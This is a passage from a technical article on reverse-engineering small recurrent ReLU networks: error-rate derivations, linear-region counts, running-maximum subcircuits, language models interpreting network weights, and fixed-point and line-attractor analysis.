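When x0 is positive, neuron 0 is on at the last step if x1 is above p·x0, and neuron 1 is on if x1 is below r·x0. Since p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, these ranges overlap. As x1 rises, the network goes from having only neuron 1 on, to having both on, to having only neuron 0 on. While both are on,

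Δ = B(r·x0 − x1) − A(x1 − p·x0) = (Ap + Br)·x0 − (A + B)·x1

The same algebra for a negative x0, which neuron 1 stores, gives three more regions. In all six, Δ has the form

Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1

and the signs of the weights guarantee that both a0 and a1 are positive. The last column gives the values for the invented network.

| x0 | x1 | Neurons on at the end | a0 | a1 | Invented network's a0 and a1 |
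|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below p·x0 | 1 | Br | B | 2.40 and 2 |
| positive | from p·x0 to r·x0 | 0 and 1 | Ap + Br | A + B | 4.02 and 4 |
| positive | above r·x0 | 0 | Ap | A | 1.62 and 2 |
| negative | above s·x0 | 0 | Aq | A | 2.50 and 2 |
| negative | from q·x0 to s·x0 | 0 and 1 | Aq + Bs | A + B | 3.98 and 4 |
| negative | below q·x0 | 1 | Bs | B | 1.48 and 2 |

The network can't make a mistake in the four regions with a single neuron on. For example, when x0 is positive and x1 is above r·x0, the second number is larger, so Δ should be negative. In this region Δ is A(p·x0 − x1), which is negative because p is at most 1 and so p·x0 ≤ x0 < x1. The same argument works in the other three regions. In each, the result depends only on how one recurrent weight compares with 1, not on the weight's exact value.

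The two regions with both neurons on are harder, because the line x0 = x1 runs through them. The right answer changes at that line, but the network's answer changes where a0·x0 = a1·x1. These lines coincide only if a0 equals a1, which the signs and ranges don't guarantee. For M(2,2), ARC found that a0 and a1 agree to about one part in 2^11 (2,048).

### The predicted error rate

When both inputs are positive, the invented network switches its answer at x1 = 1.005·x0. For the input (1, 1.002), it ends in the state (0.192, 0.198) with logits of (−0.006, 0.006), so it answers "position 1" when the right answer is position 0. When both inputs are negative, it switches at x1 = 0.995·x0, so it also gets (−1, −0.998) wrong.

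All the errors lie in two thin wedges, one for each sign, between the line where the right answer changes and the line where the network's answer does. If a0 and a1 differ by a small fraction ε, each wedge has an angle of about ε/2 radians, because near the diagonal a line's slope changes by about 2 for every radian of turn. Pairs of independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the angle of both wedges divided by the full circle:

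error rate ≈ ε / 2π

In the invented network, ε is 0.005, which gives one error in about 1,257 pairs. In M(2,2), ε is about 1/2^11, which gives one error in 2π × 2^11, or roughly 13,000 pairs. ARC reports that this is very close to the rate it measured, and that the calculation took a handful of operations, where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The match is only approximate because 2^11 is rounded. The exact coefficients would give the rate to within the computer's rounding error.

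The derivation also predicts performance on untested inputs. M(2,2) fails only when its two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%. It would therefore never fail on two different whole numbers from 1 to 100, which always differ by at least 1%. The measured accuracy on Gaussian inputs isn't enough to show this, because a few failures scattered anywhere could produce the same error rate of one in 13,000.

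The analysis takes the values of a0 and a1 from the weights and doesn't explain why they are so close. ARC thinks training probably had to tune them. That is plausible, but the finished weights can't establish it because it is a claim about the training process.

### Removing the errors

The table suggests two ways to make the network exact. One is to balance the coefficients in the two regions that have both neurons on. This requires

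A(1 − p) = B(r − 1) and A(q − 1) = B(1 − s)

In the invented network, changing p from 0.81 to 0.8 and s from 0.74 to 0.75 is enough.

The other is to get rid of those regions by setting p, q, r and s to 1, which closes the gap between p·x0 and r·x0 and the gap for negative numbers. Only one neuron is then on at the end, and the network's answer changes exactly at x0 = x1. This gives ARC's hand-built network, the two-neuron example. Its readout weights could be unequal, as long as they had the right signs.

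The hand-built network works differently from M(2,2). Close to the line x0 = x1, M(2,2) subtracts one neuron's activation from the other's, so its accuracy depends on how well the two balance. The hand-built network never has both neurons on, so its exactness doesn't explain M(2,2)'s accuracy near the line. Explaining that requires the comparison of a0 with a1.

Exactness is also fragile, because two real numbers can be arbitrarily close. If p in the hand-built network were 0.999 instead of 1, the network would start making errors. Binary addition doesn't have this problem. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) proved that a two-neuron tanh network can add binary numbers of any length without errors. At each step, the network receives one bit of each number, starting with the smallest place value, and outputs one bit of the sum.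 It has to store whether to carry a 1.

A tanh network has no linear regions to list, so Anselmi looked for separate zones of hidden-state space that correspond to the logical states of the addition. Each pair of input bits moves the hidden state from one zone into the interior of the correct next zone. Checking this for every zone and every pair of bits covers inputs of every length, whereas ARC's method would need a new list of regions for each length. Because there are gaps between the zones, the network remains exact if its weights change slightly.

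Anselmi trained the network on as few as 16 additions and then simplified the weights by hand. The proof covers one of the simplified versions. The paper also conjectures that every discrete algorithmic task has robust exact solutions like this, which suitable training can reach. The proof gives that conjecture much less support, because a range of exact weights can exist even if training doesn't reach them, and an adder is unusually easy, with four possible inputs per step and a single bit to carry.

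### Why the number of regions explodes

At each step, d neurons have up to 2^d activation patterns, so n steps allow up to 2^(dn) combinations. For M(2,2), the limit is 16, but only six occur. The gap widens in longer networks, but the number of regions still grows too fast to check them one by one.

*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a rule for counting the regions layer by layer, which also works for the steps of a recurrent network. Each new layer cuts every existing region into one or more parts, and the new total is the number of parts across all regions. If every region splits into at least two parts, the total at least doubles with each layer.

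For the AlgZoo networks, geometry limits the number of parts. The first step creates two regions, one for each sign of x0. At the second step, each neuron adds at most one boundary to each of these, which makes at most d + 1 parts. At step k, the limit is

1 + d + C(d,2) + … + C(d,k−1)

where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of d. The limits for the three networks are:

| Network | On-off combinations | Most regions possible |
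|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 2^4 = 16 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| M(4,3) | 2^12 = 4,096 | 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 |
| M(16,10) | 2^160, about 10^48 | about 4 × 10^31 |

Longer sequences are more of a problem than wider networks. For a sequence of two numbers, each extra neuron adds at most two regions, so a 100-neuron network would have no more than 202. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves a similar result for feedforward networks. With k neurons per layer, n layers and m inputs, the number of patterns grows at most in proportion to k^(mn). This limit is polynomial in the width but exponential in the depth. A longer sequence increases both the depth and the number of inputs.

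These are upper limits, and a particular network may have far fewer regions. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) shows that exponential growth is at least possible, with a layer of four neurons whose output zigzags four times as its input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output through the same layer again gives 16 pieces, and ten layers give more than a million. (The zigzag needs constant terms, which the AlgZoo networks don't have.)

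*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number of patterns at the start of training is far below the theoretical maximum, and its experiments suggest that this stays true during training. That's encouraging, but even a trillionth of the limit for M(16,10) is 4 × 10^19 regions.

ARC also objects to listing them all because an explanation with that many separate checks would contain far more information than the weights it is supposed to explain, and would take more computation than sampling.

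One can also study only inputs that keep the pattern predictable. In the comments on ARC's post, Keane found that the sequence of active neurons in M(16,10) was quite stable after a single large input. By keeping only the two largest numbers in the sequence, Keane could merge all the steps after the later one into a single linear map for each ordered pair of positions. There are only 90 such pairs, but, as before, this simplification removes the network's errors.

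### Approximate symmetries in M(4,3)

M(4,3) has at most 110 regions, so a computer could go through them all. But ARC considered the network already too deep for a list alone to be an adequate explanation, so it looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several.

In the invented network, swapping the two neurons and reversing the sign of both inputs exchanges the roles of p and s, of q and r, and of A and B. If the members of each pair were equal, the three regions for negative x0 would mirror the three for positive x0, so checking three regions would be enough.

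They are only roughly equal, though, since p is 0.81 and s is 0.74. Replacing each pair with its average gives 0.775 for p and s and 1.225 for q and r. This makes a0 and a1 exactly equal in both difficult regions, so the simplified calculation predicts no errors, when the real rate is one in 1,257. An approximate symmetry can save work, but the small departures from it may cause all the errors.

The second largest of three numbers is also the second smallest, so negating all three leaves the answer in the same position. M(4,3) may well have learned an approximate version of this symmetry, since a network with the exact symmetry would need only half as many checks.

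The detailed analysis is in two sets of notes that ARC links to, George Robinson's *Symmetric RNNs* and Jacob Hilton's *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models*. Hilton's notes derive two estimates of M(4,3)'s accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC says the method is about as efficient as sampling, but is less sure than it was with M(2,2) that the result amounts to a full understanding.

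The analysis, along with correspondence with Michael Sklar, also led to a hand-built network for three numbers that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for M(4,3). Its high accuracy is good evidence that ARC found a sound way to do the task, but weaker evidence about M(4,3), because an explanation of M(4,3) has to predict its mistakes and the hand-built network avoids nearly all of them.

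## Finding groups of connected neurons in a 432-parameter network

M(16,10) has too many linear regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for small groups of neurons that it could understand separately. A subcircuit is a group that receives little input from the rest of the network, so you can work out what it computes while ignoring every other neuron. You can then use the result to interpret the neurons that receive input from it.

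### Searching the recurrent matrix

Each row of W_hh lists the weights into one neuron, so if a neuron has few inputs, nearly all the weights in its row are close to zero. As with the invented two-neuron network, we need to rescale the neurons before we can judge which weights are close to zero.

The search can start from any neuron with a sparse row. Add the neurons that feed it, then the neurons that feed those, and continue until nothing new comes in. If the group stays small, move its neurons to the front of the matrix, which then has four blocks:

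| | From the group | From the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Into the group | A | near zero |
| Into the rest | B | C |

The group's activations g then follow an update of their own, in which w holds the group's input weights:

g' = ReLU(A g + w x)

The weights in B can be large, because they only carry information out of the group.

In M(16,10), a search that starts from neuron 4 stops at neurons 2 and 4. Starting from neuron 6 or 7 gives that neuron plus the same pair, and starting from neuron 1 gives all five. After rescaling, their weights are approximately:

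| Neuron | Weight on x | From 2 | From 4 | From 6 | From 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Rescaling can't have created the pattern in neurons 2 and 4, because it never changes a neuron's connection to itself or the product of the two connections between a pair of neurons. For this pair, the two self-connections and that product are close to 1, −1 and −1.

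### A pair that stores the running maximum

Written out, the first two rows of the table are

n2' = ReLU(n2 + n4)

n4' = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

Call the sum of the two activations m. Activations are never negative, so neuron 2 simply becomes m. For neuron 4, we can use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. (If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are zero.) This gives n4' = max(x, m) − m, so the new sum is

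n2' + n4' = m + max(x, m) − m = max(x, m)

The rest follows by induction. The pair's sum starts at zero. If the sum before a step equals the largest number so far, with zero as a minimum, then after the step it equals the larger of that value and the new number. So the pair always adds up to the running maximum, or to zero if every number has been negative.

For the inputs 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, neurons 2 and 4 go from (0, 0) to (0, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.7), then (1.1, 0). Their sums after each input are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.1. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the newest number, and neuron 4 holds any amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Smaller numbers then leave the pair at (1.1, 0). The same is true for any nonnegative maximum m, so the states (m, 0) form a line of fixed points (states that the update leaves unchanged).

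One neuron would not be enough to compute the maximum of m and x. Its next activation would be either zero or a fixed weighted sum of the two, while the maximum switches between them.

### Leaving one number out

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 all subtract the newest number from something that the hidden state already contains:

n6' = ReLU(n2 − x)

n7' = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

n1' = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Neuron 7 is the easiest. Since n2 + n4 is the running maximum m, the same identity simplifies its activation to max(m, x) − x, the largest number so far minus the newest one.

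Neuron 6 reads only neuron 2, which is always one step behind, so it doesn't yet include the number just before x, the newest number. Neuron 6 therefore holds the result of subtracting x from the largest number so far, not counting the one just before x.

To work out what neuron 1 computes, let p be the number just before x. Before x arrives, neuron 7 holds m − p, so n2 + n4 − n7 equals p. Neuron 6 holds q − p, where q is the largest number before x, excluding the one just before p. Adding p therefore gives q. Neuron 1 then compares q with x and ends up with max(q, x) − x, which is the largest number so far, excluding the one two steps before x, minus x.

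The example gives:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the third number, neuron 6 is off because it leaves out 1.1, and no other number is larger than 0.7. Neurons 7 and 1 still include 1.1, so they are on. If the first two numbers swap places, giving 1.1, 0.4, 0.7, neuron 6 is on and neuron 1 is off.

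This explains part of Keane's finding that the gap between the maximum and a later second maximum can be read from which neurons are switched off. For gaps of one and two steps, the neuron that switches off is the one that leaves out the maximum. When the maximum comes after the second maximum, no earlier number is larger than it, so all three neurons switch off, as in the row for 1.1.

### From leave-one-out maxima to an answer

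L_i is the largest number in the sequence when position i is left out. It equals the maximum of the full sequence, unless position i holds that maximum, in which case it equals the second-largest number. For the sequence 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, the values of L_i are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.1. Only L_1 differs, because position 1 (counting from 0) holds the maximum.

These values still don't give the second-largest number's position. The sequences (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) both have leave-one-out maxima of 2, 3 and 3, but the right answers are positions 1 and 2. A network also needs some way to match the value to a position. If the inputs themselves are still available at the end, this score is enough:

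score_i = x_i + 2 L_i

Every position except the maximum's has the same L_i, so among those positions the second-largest number has the highest score. It also scores higher than the maximum, whose smaller L_i subtracts twice as much as its larger x_i adds. In the example, the scores are 2.6, 2.5 and 2.9, so position 2 has the highest score.

ARC built a network by hand that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima for sequences of ten numbers. It has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time. The weights of neuron 1 suggest how to get the maxima that the trained network's five neurons don't compute. A new neuron with the same weights, reading from neuron 1 instead of neuron 6, leaves out the number one step older than the one neuron 1 leaves out. Adding seven neurons this way completes the set, for a total of 12 neurons.

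Ten more neurons could store the inputs, each passing its number along at every step. That makes 22 neurons in total, although ARC's network may use a different arrangement. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so this design would fail mainly on Gaussian sequences with fewer than two positive numbers. About 1% of sequences are like this, so its accuracy would also be about 99%.

### Where the account stops

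ARC says it could not take the explanation much further, partly because it relies on the sparse connections of five neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser ones. Those 11 must also contribute to the network's output, since Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy.

In the comments on ARC's post, Keane divided the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons, with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. These groups are based partly on how the neurons behave, so they aren't necessarily subcircuits that can be solved separately.

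The second obstacle is that ARC can't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. After the last number, neurons 2, 6 and 1 each supply the maximum of all the numbers but one, leaving out positions 9, 8 and 7 respectively. ARC doesn't identify trained neurons that do this for the other seven positions.

The derivations also treat weights near 1 as 1 and weights near 0 as 0, and ARC hasn't tracked the resulting errors. Even small errors could matter because the network has to carry the running maximum through many steps. Suppose both weights into neuron 2 were 0.98. A maximum of 1.1 at position 0 would shrink to 0.94 by the time the tenth number arrived, so the network would treat a tenth number of 1.0 as a new maximum. ARC says the errors matter more for more complex neurons. Neuron 1, for example, combines four activations that are themselves approximate.

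So the evidence is much better for the five neurons than for the algorithm as a whole. Their formulas come from the trained weights and are approximately true of M(16,10) itself. The 22-neuron network shows that a ReLU network can solve the task with leave-one-out maxima, but not that training found this solution. M(16,10) has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a neuron-for-neuron copy. Keane's spiral also suggests that it represents positions by an angle in hidden-state space, not by giving each number its own neuron.

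M(16,10) also makes different mistakes from the 22-neuron design sketched above. Sequences with fewer than two positive numbers would cause most of that design's errors, but they can cause at most about a quarter of M(16,10)'s errors.

ARC expects that an adequate estimate of the accuracy will have to combine features like these with the region-by-region approach that worked on smaller networks, and that most of this will have to be automated. It calls this "a formidable research challenge". The findings come from a single network, which Zihao Chen trained before ARC standardised its code. AlgZoo offers five more of the same shape, trained from different random seeds, and a good method should work on those too.

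### Giving the weights to a language model

Rescaling neurons and proving small identities by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, could work out what small networks do from their weights and could write working weights for new ones. They called this weight-space programming.

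*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on 210 tasks with small networks. Astra received the weights and could write programs to analyse them, but it couldn't train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83%), and in almost half of the passing attempts it never ran the network.

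One task closely resembled ARC's search. Astra had to find exactly how many steps each of four outputs takes to repeat in 23-neuron recurrent ReLU networks that run without input. Astra rescaled the neurons until every weight was a whole number. This revealed pairs of neurons that act as counters, returning to their starting value after a fixed number of steps.

In one network, two counters with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincided every 16,264 steps. Each coincidence drove a chain of four more counters, so the last output repeated only after 26,966,815,349,760 steps. A permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra solved all 20 of these networks without running any of them.

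In another task, Astra had to list every neuron in a feedforward network that could be switched off, alone or together with one other, without ever changing the output. There were nine networks, with between 384 and 3,072 hidden neurons each. The traps included neurons that are on for only about a billionth of the allowed inputs. Testing random inputs would probably miss their effect, so Astra used small optimisation problems to prove which neurons can never switch on. Its answers were correct for all nine networks.

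Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani generated the networks for both tasks with a program instead of training them. Astra passed all 478 attempts on weights constructed this way. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and the other two came from a task where it had to write a classifier without being given any weights.

The two groups differ in more than training, however. Most of the failures also involved unseen photographs or other real data. When the weights came from training, Astra failed 31% of attempts that depended on unseen data, but only 6% of those that didn't. M(16,10) belongs with the easier cases in this respect, because its inputs come from a known Gaussian distribution. But those cases involved tasks like adapting a classifier to a changed sensor, so the low failure rate is weak evidence of whether Astra could derive M(16,10)'s accuracy.

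Astra also did well at finding groups in partly trained recurrent networks. It had to merge two GRU networks of 64 neurons each into one with as few as 44. About 48 neurons in each source network updated almost linearly, and Astra found that the two groups shared a memory of 15 or 16 dimensions. It succeeded in all 70 attempts, though the researchers had planted the shared structure.

It was much less reliable at choosing which neurons mattered in trained image classifiers. The task was to merge two classifiers into one of the same size, without any photographs. Only half of the retrained neurons in each classifier helped classify photographs. In the harder versions, the researchers had trained the other half to respond to artificial images.

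In its failed attempts, Astra judged neurons by their activity on images it had made itself, which made the idle neurons look important. It also assumed that some ReLU neurons were always on and merged them into linear maps. One merged network agreed with the originals on all 36 of Astra's test images but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on photographs. As the idle neurons became more misleading, Astra's passes fell from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10.

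In one failed network, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani put the missing ReLUs back, which restored the lost accuracy. Putting back the neurons Astra had deleted didn't help. In a similar task, Astra first proved from the signs of the weights that the neurons could never be off, and it passed all 70 attempts. Treating M(16,10)'s small weights as zero is a similar simplification, and we can't tell how much harm it does without a bound on the error.

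Newer models may already have fewer of these problems. Astra passed 43% of 30 attempts chosen from the tasks where it had done worst, while its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 97%. Choosing Astra's worst results exaggerates the difference, but Astra 6.2 also passed 14 of the 15 attempts that used unseen photographs, while Astra passed one.

A language model without tools has a harder job. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, which couldn't run code, the weights of trained image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, and asked what the networks had learned. Claude was good at local arithmetic, and worked out from stored statistics, for instance, that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

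Opus 5.5's interpretations relied heavily on familiar datasets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 recognised networks trained on it and correctly identified a split in the output weights between vehicles and animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs. Opus 5.5 found the split in its new place but still named the classes in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also described a 99.57%-accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photos, and read the output for trees as "frog".

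Opus 5.5 seems to have read the first and last layers closely and guessed the meaning of the rest. The evidence for this is limited, because Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Opus 5.5 to compute a network's output for a specific input. Following that many weights without a calculator may also be impossible for any reader.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar limit with Astra. Astra named the right game all 12 times when they showed it four trained game-playing networks three times each, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. But on networks they had trained to play three new games, it recovered where things were on the board and mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the input weights.

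Networks that language models write are much easier to read. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write networks for the game Breakout. These networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the MIT researchers' trained network of the same shape scored 25. The comparison favors Astra, because better-tuned training scores far higher. Opus 5.5 and Astra then each translated an Astra-written Breakout network into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

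The translation worked because the network was already close to a program. The version from the MIT experiment uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of its neurons act as on-off switches. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 21 networks that language models wrote for language tasks. In those networks, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 95% of the rest are small integers or powers of two. The five solved neurons in M(16,10) also look roughly like parts of a program, but most of the other 11 don't.

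Written networks do worse on tasks with no short program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy in Goworek and colleagues' tests, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. Written solutions can also be hard to combine with training. One game-playing network that *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* examined lost most of its success after a single standard training update.

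## Finding fixed points and linearising the dynamics

ARC could solve five neurons of M(16,10) because each took input from only a few others, with weights close to whole numbers. Few neurons in trained networks are that simple, so researchers often study how the whole hidden state changes instead. Under a constant input, the network updates its hidden state by the same rule at every step. This rule leaves a few states, called fixed points, unchanged. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, so its behaviour there is easy to calculate.

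### The standard procedure

The usual search for fixed points comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). Write F(h) for the state that follows h under the chosen constant input. The search minimises

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else.

A researcher first runs the trained network on ordinary inputs and saves its hidden states. An optimiser then starts from each of several hundred randomly chosen saved states and adjusts h, with the weights fixed, until q stops falling. The researcher keeps the results with q close enough to zero and removes duplicates. Because q usually has many minima, the starting states affect which ones the optimiser finds. States the network has visited are the best choice, for the same reason that Krause and colleagues sampled their states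 along the network's paths.

Letting the network run until it settles is simpler, but finds only stable fixed points, which attract every nearby state. It misses saddles, which attract nearby states along most directions and repel them along one or a few. Saddles often sit on the border between two stable states, so they can explain how a network switches from one to the other.

The next step is to linearise the dynamics around the fixed point using the Jacobian J, a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which neuron i's next activation changes with neuron j's current one. A small displacement v from the fixed point becomes about Jv after one step and J²v after two. In the AlgZoo ReLU networks, J is W_hh with zeros in the rows of the neurons that are off, and Jv and J²v are exact until a neuron switches on or off.

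An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. After k steps, a displacement along it has grown or shrunk by λ^k. The network therefore forgets displacements whose eigenvalue is below 1 in size, keeps those at 1, and amplifies those above 1. A negative eigenvalue reverses the displacement at every step, and a pair of complex ones rotates it. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks changed continuously in time, where the dividing line is a real part of zero.)

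Their main example was a network of 1,000 neurons that stored three bits. It received brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three inputs, and each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding input. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two each had four unstable directions and served no obvious purpose.

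Sussillo and Barak also checked that the network used a saddle to change its memory. For one transition, they raised the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle, then crossed into the new memory. This test is much better evidence of the saddle's role than its position on a plot.

The choice of constant input also matters. For the three-bit network, they set it to zero because the pulses were short and they wanted to know what happened between pulses. A second network, with 200 neurons, generated sine waves at a frequency set by a constant input. Its fixed points existed only while that input was on. The network's state circled far from these points, but their unstable eigenvalues closely predicted all 51 frequencies.

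### Slow points and line attractors

Separate fixed points can store a few bits, but a network that has to store any number within a range needs a continuum of them. The simplest is a line attractor, which is a line of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller eigenvalues in every other direction. The state's position along the line represents the stored number. If noise pushes the state off the line, the state decays back to it, but an input that pushes the state along the line has a lasting effect.

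Training seldom produces an exact line of fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two pulses. This requires storing two numbers, so the network needs a plane instead of a line. The trained network had only two true fixed points, but it also had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where q was small but not zero. Running the network for 1,000 seconds showed that the state drifted along this sheet. A normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so for the task the sheet worked as well as a plane of fixed points.

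In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a more practical task. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In each kind they found about 500 approximate fixed points with q below 10⁻⁸. The points lay along a curve that lined up with the readout. Words like "great" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words like "bad" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

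They also converted each eigenvalue into a memory length:

τ = 1 / |log |λ||

The time constant of a decaying displacement is the number of steps it takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The reviews averaged 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

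In this account, the network keeps a running total of good and bad words, which shouldn't depend on their order. A year later, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) tested the network on reviews with the words in random order. Accuracy fell by about 4%, almost to the level of a basic model that adds up a score for each word. The line attractor therefore explained the performance that the basic model could match, but not the network's advantage over it.

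The missing part was the effect of words like "not" and "extremely". These push the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps, and the network responds differently to other words while the state is there. The detours lie outside the two largest principal components, so plots of those components showed the line but not the detours. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's sensitivity to the next word. When they added these effects to the basic model, it recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage.

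Some reported line attractors may not be lines of fixed points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reanalysed one and concluded that its slow points lie on a curve leading to a single stable fixed point. The state moves slowly along this curve and slows further as it nears the fixed point. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart over a short trial, but over a long one the slow curve would lose the stored number, while a true line attractor would keep it.

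### The running-maximum pair as a line attractor

Neurons 2 and 4 of M(16,10), which together store the largest number so far, are small enough to check by hand. With the idealised weights and an input of zero, their update is

n2' = ReLU(n2 + n4)

n4' = ReLU(−n2 − n4)

The states (m, 0) with m ≥ 0 form the line of fixed points found earlier. When m is positive, neuron 2 stays on and neuron 4 stays off, so the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and 0.

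The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the direction (1, 0). Moving the state this way changes the stored maximum, and the change lasts. The eigenvalue of 0 belongs to (1, −1), which shifts activation between the neurons without changing their sum, and the next step removes any such shift. The states (0.4, 0.7) and (1.1, 0) differ only in this way, and both lead to (1.1, 0). The pair is therefore an exact line attractor, or half of one, since m can't be negative. (At m = 0 both neurons are exactly at the point where ReLU switches, so there is no Jacobian.)

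With the input held at 1, all fixed points with m below 1 disappear, because the pair replaces any smaller maximum with 1. This is correct for the task, but a search with that input would not show that the pair can also store maxima below 1.

The trained weights are only approximately 1, and even small errors can make a strict search miss useful memory states. Suppose again that both weights into neuron 2 are 0.98. The eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.98, the memory length is about 50 steps, and the only true fixed point is the origin. At (m, 0), q is 0.0002m². With m = 1, this is 20,000 times the threshold that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used. A search with their threshold would accept only states with m below about 0.007, so it would find no useful memory, even though the pair still holds 83% of its first number at the end of a ten-number sequence. The threshold should therefore depend on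 how long the network has to remember and on the scale of the neurons, since rescaling them changes q.

### A memory without fixed points

The two-neuron example network also stores a number, but its memory is invisible to a fixed-point search. With an input of zero, the update is

h0' = ReLU(h1 − h0)

h1' = ReLU(h0 − h1)

At most one of these can be positive. If h0 is the larger activation, the next state has neuron 0 off and neuron 1 on, so it can't equal the current one. The same argument applies if h1 is larger, which leaves the origin as the only fixed point.

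But the state (a, 0) becomes (0, a), which becomes (a, 0) again, so the network keeps the number a indefinitely by passing it back and forth between its neurons. Looking for slow points doesn't help, because the state moves a long way at every step. At (a, 0), q is a², so the optimiser shrinks a towards zero and returns the origin.

The remedy is to search for states that return after two steps, by using F(F(h)) in place of F(h) in the formula for q. Every (a, 0) and every (0, a) is then a fixed point. To get the two-step Jacobian at (a, 0), multiply the Jacobians of the two steps, with the later one on the left:

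| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First step, only neuron 1 on | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Second step, only neuron 0 on | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both steps | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The product has eigenvalues 1 and 0, exactly like the running-maximum pair.

Even the two-step search would fail on the invented ten-parameter network used earlier to explain M(2,2). Its rescaled connections between the neurons are 1.2 and 1.25, so (a, 0) becomes (0, 1.2a) and then (1.5a, 0). If the input stayed at zero, the activations would grow without limit. This growth does no harm because the network stops after two numbers. Training doesn't constrain what such a network would do after that, so its long-run behaviour is a poor guide to its mechanism.

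Larger networks can also store information without stable fixed points. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, and all 40 used line attractors. They then trained another network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict the activity of an ordinary one. It learned the task with oscillations. The search still returned fixed points, but they were unstable, and the network didn't directly use them to store the total. A network trained with the same penalty to remember three bits also worked without stable fixed points for its memories.

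These results fit a claim in the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) that networks trained on the same task often have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Ordinary training seems to favour fixed points, which helps the method. But Qian and Pehlevan show that the task doesn't require them, so finding fixed points in a network doesn't prove that the network relies on them to perform the task. Torre and colleagues' networks, for instance, have a single fixed point that explains little of their output.

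### Exact search in ReLU networks

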